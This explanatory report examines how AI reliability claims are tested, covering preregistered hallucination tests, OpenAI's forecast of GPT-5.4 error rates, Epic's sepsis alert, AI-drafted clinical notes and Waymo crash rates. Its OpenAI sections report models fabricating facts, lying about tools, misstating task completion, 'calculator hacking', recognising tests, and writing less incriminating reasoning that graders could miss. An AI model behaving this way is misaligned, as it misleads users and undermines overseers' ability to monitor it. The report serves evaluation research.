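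| Sample size | The tester continues until the assistant has attempted 2,000 answers. |
| Tries | One per question. After a technical fault the tester repeats the question once, and a second fault counts as an abstention. |
| Grading | Two insurance specialists separately check every answer against the policy. A third settles disagreements. |
| Decision rule | The claim succeeds if no more than 12 answers contain a hallucination and the assistant abstains on no more than 15% of questions. |
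| Pilot runs | The company tried three prompts on the same 200 questions. They produced 1, 4 and 2 answers with hallucinations, and it chose the first prompt. The new sample excludes those questions. |
| Changes | The tester dates and explains each one. |
| Publication | The tester publishes all the counts within 60 days, whatever the result. |

Twelve answers in 2,000 is 0.6%, which is well below the advertised limit of 1% to allow for luck. If the true rate were 1%, the tester would expect 20 such answers and would have only about a 4% chance of finding 12 or fewer. A product with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time. A company that wants to advertise "below 1%" therefore needs a product with a true rate considerably lower than 1%.

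The cap on abstentions stops the assistant from passing by declining every difficult question. The pilot results come with a warning against relying on the best prompt's 0.5%, since three equally good prompts could easily produce counts of 1, 4 and 2.

### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists adopted preregistration after discovering that many of their findings could not be replicated. In 2015 a large collaboration published its attempts to repeat 100 studies. Vaccaro reports that 97% of the original studies found a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the repeats, and that the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

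She also cites research suggesting that preregistration helps, including a 2021 paper by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens that compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Across this research, preregistered studies generally find smaller effects and more often find none.

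This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of filing a plan. Journals also promise to publish registered reports, so more negative findings appear in print. Researchers who choose the format may be more careful than their colleagues, or may use it for riskier ideas. The fall in positive results in large heart trials after registration is hard to interpret for similar reasons.

A hallucination rate is also an estimate, while most of these psychology studies tested whether an effect exists. Comparing registered and unregistered rates for the same models on similar questions would provide more relevant evidence.

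### How AI tests differ from drug trials

An AI developer can run an entire test privately before registering it, which a drug company could hardly do with a large trial that takes years and needs hundreds of patients. In *LuthorSQL*, several results came less than ten minutes after the plan. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment".

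Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because a researcher can try many set-ups and report only one. She is right about the need, but her main remedy, the history of pilot runs, depends on researchers' honesty. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, describes a trial of a registration form with six doctoral students. Even though the researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration, three students said that they would have responded to disappointing scores with steps that could have made their results unreliable, such as adjusting the model and trying again on the test data. Hullman concludes that "it's still an honor system".

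Testing on new questions drawn after registration would reduce the need to trust the developer. In the earlier example of ten equally good versions with a true hallucination rate of 5%, the best one scored about 4% by luck. If the developer registers that version and repeats the test on the same questions, it may well get 4% again. If an outsider draws new questions after the registration, the expected rate goes back to 5%. The developer can still run as many tests as it likes beforehand, but only real improvements will lower the expected rate on the new questions.

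Models also change after release, sometimes under the same name, while an approved drug normally keeps the same active ingredient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study as a threat to the study's validity and recommends fixing the model version. Fixing the version prevents this problem, but customers may be using a different version by the time the results appear. To address this, a developer can commit in its registration to repeating the test after each major update and publishing every result.

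The third difference is that published test questions can leak into training data and affect the results, whereas publishing a trial's plan doesn't change how patients respond to the drug. Carro and colleagues note that recent system cards from large developers give very little information about whether test questions overlap with training data. A developer can avoid the leak by registering only its method for choosing questions, or a hash of the questions, but its own staff could still tune the model to any questions they have seen.

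Having an independent tester control the questions addresses both this problem and private rehearsal by the developer. After the developer files its plan, the tester writes or draws the questions, runs the test and keeps the questions. The Stanford researchers who tested legal research tools were similarly independent because they wrote their own queries. Independent control matters more when a developer makes the claim, as OpenAI did when it registered a forecast of GPT-5.4's error rates.

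Holding the questions in custody does not keep them secret if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every question during the test. The tester then needs an agreement that the developer will not keep or train on the questions, or must run the model on hardware that the developer can't observe. Otherwise, the tester should treat the questions as used and draw new ones next time. Drawing new ones is affordable for short factual questions, but much less so for medical notes that specialists have to grade by hand.

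## OpenAI's registered forecast of GPT-5.4's error rates

In March 2026 OpenAI registered a forecast of how often a new model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It later measured the rates in real conversations and published them next to the forecasts. Unlike a published test rate, the forecast committed OpenAI to a claim about ordinary use. Parts of it turned out badly wrong.

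### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, reuses conversations that people have already had with an older model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the older model and cut each one off after a user's message.
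2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader with the same instructions counts the misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

Suppose someone planned a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asked when a museum opens. GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to and including that question and writes its own answer. If it falsely claims to have checked the museum's website, the grader counts the reply under "lying about tools".

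The mix of questions is realistic because real users asked them. But users of the older model may ask for different things once they have a more capable model, and the simulation covers only one reply. When the researchers simulated several turns, the estimates did not noticeably improve.

OpenAI forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, an older OpenAI model, graded the replies.

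The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from its own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, its coding product Codex, and other companies' software that runs on its models. The forecasts therefore do not cover a lawyer who uploads a contract or a hospital whose record-keeping software uses GPT-5.4.

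### What OpenAI registered, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Thinking. |
| 6 March | The researchers register their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule. |
| 12–26 March | Users have the conversations that OpenAI will later measure. |
| 20 April | The researchers register amended forecasts. |
| 21 April | They look at the outcomes for the first time. |

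Williams and colleagues say the 6 March registration came before the release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. Measurement was supposed to start seven days after release and began on 12 March, which also suggests a 5 March release. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the conversations to be measured had not yet taken place on either date.

The April amendment matters more because it replaced all the forecasts after the conversations had been on OpenAI's servers for more than three weeks. The researchers had made the simulation more realistic but kept the categories, measurement period, hypotheses and scoring rule. They state that none of them looked at the outcomes until the day after the amendment. They accurately call the new forecasts "outcome-blinded" and don't claim to have made them before the release. The registry's time stamp shows only when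 they filed the forecasts, so readers have to trust OpenAI that nobody had already looked at the outcomes.

For harassment, the new simulation's forecast was less accurate than the estimate in the system card. In the card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which is about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The amended forecast, which used the new simulation, was 36.5 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 63.4. The two forecasts may not be strictly comparable, because the card's estimate leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards.

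The researchers registered three hypotheses:

- **Main hypothesis:** the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model.
- **Second hypothesis:** they would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. Only nine of the 20 categories have such a test.
- **Third hypothesis:** no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

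The main hypothesis sets a sensible minimum standard. A simulation takes much more work than reusing the old rates, so it should predict more accurately than they do. Weather forecasters similarly compare their predictions with the assumption that tomorrow will be like today.

### The scoring rule

The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. If a forecast gives each reply a probability p of misbehaviour, and K of N replies misbehave, the penalty is

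−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N.

Forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating the true rate, so they gain nothing by deliberately forecasting higher or lower.

The rule gives common kinds of misbehaviour much more weight than rare ones. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is about 100 times as large when the true rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 3 per 100,000. A few common categories can therefore determine the average.

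To compare two sets of forecasts, the researchers subtracted one set's penalty from the other's in each category and averaged the differences. If neither set were better, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. They therefore recalculated the average with every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

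### How accurate the forecasts were

| Forecasts | Better than reusing old rates | p | Better than the usual tests | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| Amended 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The main hypothesis had no significant support at any stage. The simulation did better than the old rates in slightly more than half of the categories, but after the corrections its average penalty was higher than theirs.

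The second hypothesis did well with the amended forecasts. But after seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from the usual tests. Correcting it made those estimates more accurate and raised the p-value to 0.047. Nine categories give 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of them favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did; if 26 had, the result would not have been significant.

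Williams and colleagues write that this result should not be called confirmatory, a term for analyses that researchers specify before seeing the data. Under a stricter standard that counts only the forecasts from March, neither hypothesis has significant support.

The third hypothesis held, in that the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. In about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% should appear about 20 times and would almost certainly appear at least ten times. But the researchers assumed that their audit detects every behaviour that occurs ten times or more. Their evidence is that the audit detected one behaviour from GPT-5.1 when they ran it on older data.

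The best-known result is more favourable. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether a behaviour would become more or less common, compared with 54% for standard tests. The article said the method "held up" and did not mention the main hypothesis.

The 92% is 12 correct predictions out of 13, and the 54% is 7 out of 13. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the usual tests predicted two. The researchers made the other nine predictions retrospectively, for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All 13 cases concern harmful content, so the 92% gives no information about hallucinations.

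The 13 cases also include only those in which the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. With smaller changes included, the simulation got the direction right in 20 of 27 cases, and the usual tests did in 16.

The researchers made a similar selection when they compared the simulation with GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this selection guarantees that the old rate is off by at least that factor in each category, and nobody can know before the release which categories will qualify. The old rates were more accurate in six of the other nine categories.

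OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts across several releases were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that much would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. However, going by the published rates for GPT-5.4, forecasts that simply reused GPT-5.2's rates would also have been off by a median factor of about 1.5.

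OpenAI's summary does not mention that the main hypothesis failed, but the full paper reports this along with the results from all three stages. In this respect the paper is much better than the antidepressant articles that left out the failed outcome.

### Fabricated facts

The categories closest to hallucination show both how useful the simulation can be and how far off. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

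| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misrepresents work completion | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation did best on "lying about tools", a category that includes invented search results. The category's rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. A forecast that reused the old model's rate would have missed it.

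The forecast for fabricated facts implied that the rate would fall by about half from GPT-5.2's level, but the rate rose by a fifth. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, whereas reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of only 1.2. The researchers' comparison of accuracy on large changes does not include this case because the change was small.

The researchers also made a transcription error in the registration, entering GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the simulation look better, because its forecast of 127 was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay at 74. With the correct rate, the simulation's forecast was less accurate than assuming no change. Recalculating the scores from the published rates shows that correcting this number accounts for almost all of the increase in the main result's p-value from 0.20 to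 0.66.

Williams and colleagues disclosed the error, and both of their corrections made their method look worse. But nobody outside OpenAI could have spotted the error from the registration alone, because the correct number came from private data.

The observed rate of 322 per 100,000 replies, or 0.32%, is far below the hallucination rates in OpenAI's system cards. For GPT-5.2, for example, OpenAI reported a major factual error in 5.8% of responses, more than 20 times that model's rate of fabricated facts.

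The definition probably explains most of the gap. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents information as true when its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, indicates that it is not. If a model gives the wrong year for a battle and treats that year as correct in its reasoning, the reply is a hallucination but not a fabricated fact. It would be both if the model had written in its reasoning that it had no source and would make up a year. The category therefore leaves out ordinary mistakes, which are much of what users mean by hallucinations.

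The choice of conversations widens the gap for newer models. OpenAI now measures hallucinations mainly on conversations where users flagged an error, while the simulation uses a random sample, which includes many requests that involve few facts.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that on flagged prompts the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. Fortune (2026) gave both percentages in a sentence that does not mention the flagged prompts. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, fabricated facts became 20% more common in ordinary use. Both results can be right if GPT-5.4 made fewer mistakes overall but more often stated something its own reasoning had marked as false.

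The measurements may also be inaccurate. Before grading, software removes names and other identifying details from the conversations. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warned that this may cause replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, and might affect two models differently. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI added that the grader for this category is known to have lower precision, so more of the replies it flags are fine.

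If the grader wrongly flagged two in every 1,000 sound replies, about 200 of the 322 flags per 100,000 replies would be mistakes. Williams and colleagues write that OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but they give no false-alarm rate.

OpenAI cited these problems when its simulations predicted more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That caution is reasonable, but it should apply equally to a decrease. If the company later advertises one, readers will need to know that the grader has improved.

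### The forecast for calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. A user may then think an answer comes from a web page when the model only calculated it.

OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, but the rate tripled instead.

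To find the cause of the forecast error, the researchers reran the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations. This removed any difference between what GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's users had asked. If that difference had caused the error, the new simulation should have come close to the observed rate. The error remained large, so the cause was mainly a difference between the simulation and the live product.

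Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and say they have since dealt with this. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because developers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But they made this estimate after the fact, and only a new forecast can test it.

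OpenAI's later checks suggest some improvement. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with the live product. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. Several of the errors in the second group were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, but this is weaker evidence of its absence because the earlier simulation missed so much of it.

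Tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on the outside world. A web page may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model edit real files could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding tasks, OpenAI therefore gives another model access to the original session and a copy of the code, and has it invent realistic tool results. When a grader was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

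### Can models tell that it is a test?

A low error rate in a test means less if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already influenced tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. Williams and colleagues did not examine whether detecting a test also changes hallucination rates, but a model might well check its answers more carefully if it detected a factual quiz.

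The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, and 5.1% of the simulated ones. For six groups of conventional tests, including coding tasks and mathematics problems, it was right at least 98.9% of the time. It seems to have identified most of these tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

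Similarly, in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, GPT-5.2's reasoning included discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it, compared with 0.8% to 76% in the conventional tests.

The advantage may be smaller for newer models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which signs of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. In September 2026, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference.

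According to a reply in the comments under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models seem to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. These things also happen in real work, so even a perfectly realistic simulation would sometimes make models suspicious.

### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outsiders can run much of the same test on WildChat, a public collection of about one million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which Sheahan and Carroll used in place of private traffic. Users shared these conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

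Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using 100,000 conversations for each. The estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. If the true rate were 100 per 100,000, an average error with WildChat would give an estimate of about 244 if too high or 41 if too low. With private data, the estimate would be about 175 or 57. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

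This is surprisingly good for such old data. Sheahan and Carroll note that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and that 3% are only a greeting. GPT-5.1 still showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although nobody was discussing that behaviour when those conversations took place.

Outsiders have a more basic problem with fabricated facts, because the definition depends on the model's reasoning, which developers generally do not let them see in full. Without the reasoning, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper's analysis. The error rose more in some categories, and Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. An outside tester would do better to use a definition that does not require the reasoning, such as whether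 a claim is false, and to check claims against reliable sources.

Unlike private data, WildChat allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of those models had also appeared in an earlier assessment with Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

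They warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias. A grader from another company would have been a better check, and an outsider who repeats the test can use one.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI published its forecasts, hypotheses and observed rates, so anyone can recalculate the scores. But the conversations are private, so outsiders can't recalculate the observed rates, confirm that the sample was random, or check whether the excluded conversations would have given similar results.

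GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so any mistake it makes consistently affects both rates. If it missed half of all fabricated facts, a true rate of 600 per 100,000 would appear as 300 in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast would look perfect. An accurate forecast therefore shows that OpenAI can predict its grader's count, but not that the count is right.

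Changes in how models reason could also distort the rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If a model makes up a date without first writing that it doesn't know the right one, the grader has no grounds to count the date as fabricated. The measured rate could then fall even though users receive just as many false dates.

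A forecast is also useful as evidence only if the developer later checks it. OpenAI published simulated rates for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but said in the GPT-5.6 card in July that it could not fairly compare them with real use because it had changed the simulation software too much since April. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future cards. If OpenAI kept a working copy of the old software and grader until it had measured the rates in real use, it could improve the method for the next model and still score the forecast for the last one.

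## Accuracy in use: a hospital sepsis alert and driverless cars

OpenAI used private conversations to measure GPT-5.4's error rates in the field, so nobody outside the company can repeat the count. Hospitals can more easily check the prediction software they buy, because their records show both what the software predicted and what happened to the patient. Driverless cars in the United States are also easier to check, because companies must report crashes to the government. Neither product writes text, so neither can hallucinate, but outsiders have compared the published reliability figures for both with their performance in ordinary use.

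### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Prompt treatment matters, but the early signs are vague. Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

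Epic's information sheet gave the model an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published results for 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or two thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 843 of them, so about seven in eight alerts were false.

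Many of the correct alerts would not have helped much either, because only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

Readers can't learn any of this from an AUC. A nurse deciding whether to stop other work for an alert needs to know how often alerts are right, which also depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is in the hospital.

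### Why the two figures differed

Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh pointed out that billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments.

A later study suggests how much the definition of sepsis can affect a model's measured accuracy. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits, using the same patients and model scores for each definition. The AUC was 0.85 by the CDC's definition, 0.89 by the one most common in research and 0.94 by one based on Medicare's quality measure.

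Timing also favoured Epic's figure. When Epic developed the model, it treated sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. But clinicians sometimes recognise sepsis late or miss it, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the model raises the patient's score at 12:15. A test that counts this as a correct prediction credits the model with the doctor's suspicion. The Michigan team left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Follow-up work described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

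The patients may have differed too. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Dutta and colleagues' results show a similar effect within one hospital group. By the research definition, the newer version had an AUC of 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Most visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including many people who are obviously not very ill makes a high AUC easier to achieve.

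Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed to the original gap. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. That seems fair, but hospitals buy an early warning system to learn of cases their staff have not yet spotted, and the Michigan test came much closer to measuring whether the alert does this.

### Epic's reply

As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

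The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and changing it would not have helped much. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so it would have stayed at 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would still have missed at least two thirds of cases. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, though a hospital has to weigh it against the thousands of false alarms.

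Later that summer, Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed a more favourable study, from MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University, in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. According to the article, the study found that sepsis warnings helped staff give patients better care. Both studies can be right, because an alert with many false alarms may still speed up treatment. But faster treatment does not make the AUC on the information sheet correct.

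### The revised model

Epic released a new version in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that work on it began in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out. Epic switched to the research definition, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ damage along with a suspected infection. Hospitals can also retrain the new version on their own patients' data.

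*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the sepsis alert in four US health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it at three hospitals in the Boston area.

| Version | Tested by | Hospital visits | AUC |
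|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Epic | 405,000 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Original | Michigan team, 2021 | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Revised | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Revised | Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Revised | Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition |
| Revised | Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 per visit, 0.62 per prediction |

This time the results supported the developer's figure. Wong and colleagues also ran the original version on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site. However, their source for Epic's figure is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic, so a hospital comparing products could hardly look it up. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

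False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available, because those scores are unreliable. They therefore excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share of the hospital's sepsis cases that the model caught to about 42%.

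Using the alerts can also affect how accurate they appear. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to the new model, so the effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues, and Tuttle and colleagues, avoided the problem by testing the model while staff could not see its scores.

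### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tuttle and colleagues calculated AUCs of 0.86 and 0.62 from the same visits. For the higher figure, they used one score per visit. If the patient developed sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before it began. Otherwise, they took the highest score from the whole stay. For the lower figure, they went through each visit hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

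A patient might trigger three alerts on Monday and a fourth on Thursday, just before developing sepsis. The per-visit method counts the whole visit as one correct prediction, while the hourly method counts Monday's alerts as false, as the doctor who answered them would. There were 6 false alerts for every true one under the per-visit method and 24 under the hourly method. Hallucination rates change in much the same way when testers count claims instead of responses.

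The hourly figure in this study may be unusually low because Tuttle and colleagues used a version that had not been retrained on local patients. Dutta and colleagues retrained theirs and got an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon. Still, a hospital that knows only the per-visit AUC will underestimate how often false alarms interrupt its staff.

### AI-drafted notes in routine use

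Researchers can check a sepsis alert against later test results. Notes that AI tools draft from a conversation between doctor and patient are harder to check, because a clinic may keep no other record of the conversation.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports physicians' ratings of AI-drafted notes from their own consultations. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used a tool that listened to consultations and drafted 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day, using a short form that asked about four kinds of problem and how dangerous each would be if nobody corrected it.

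They reported hallucinations in 41 drafts (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). In 33 drafts (9.3%), the tool misused something that had come up, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm, such as stating that a patient without diabetes had it.

With 356 drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate runs from about 8% to 15%. The more serious uncertainty is how many hallucinations the physicians missed, since they were working from memory. Most also rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, so the sample may not be typical. And they were volunteers, who may be more forgiving of a tool they wanted to try.

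These error rates are for drafts, which physicians can correct before signing. The study did not count the errors that remained. In a subset of 960 notes, physicians left 15% completely unedited, but nobody knows how many of those needed editing.

At Davis, physicians rated the hallucinations in 9 of 356 drafts, about one in 40, as serious. That is far higher than the rate Pieces Technologies advertised, one severe hallucination in 100,000 summaries. The products and the definitions of "severe" differ, so this comparison cannot show that Pieces was wrong.

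Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much such a rate depends on the reviewer. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, rather than live ones, through three commercial tools, then had AI models compare the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. By their strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. This is close to the 32% of drafts with at least one problem at Davis, but probably by coincidence. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a sample of the notes under different standards, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

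Most of that range came from the instructions. The same model confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors when the researchers told it to reject any it could defensibly reject, and 79% when they gave it a lenient instruction. The strict count may be too low. A physician on the research team, who did not know which findings had been accepted, agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors but thought all nine rejected ones in the sample were genuine too.

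### Waymo's crash rate

If faulty AI harms a hospital patient, nobody has to report the harm to a central body, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes over that distance instead of about 1,020. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car.

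The human rate takes more work to construct than Waymo's own:

1. **Local crashes.** Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, on both sides of the comparison.
2. **Vehicles in crashes.** A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because the mileage total includes both cars.
3. **Location.** Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, which tend to be busy and have more crashes.
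4. **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human rate because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.

The last adjustment is the easiest to question, since the 32% is a national estimate and reporting may vary between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Crashes in which an airbag went off provide a second check, because Waymo makes no such adjustment for them, and its rate for those was also 82% lower.

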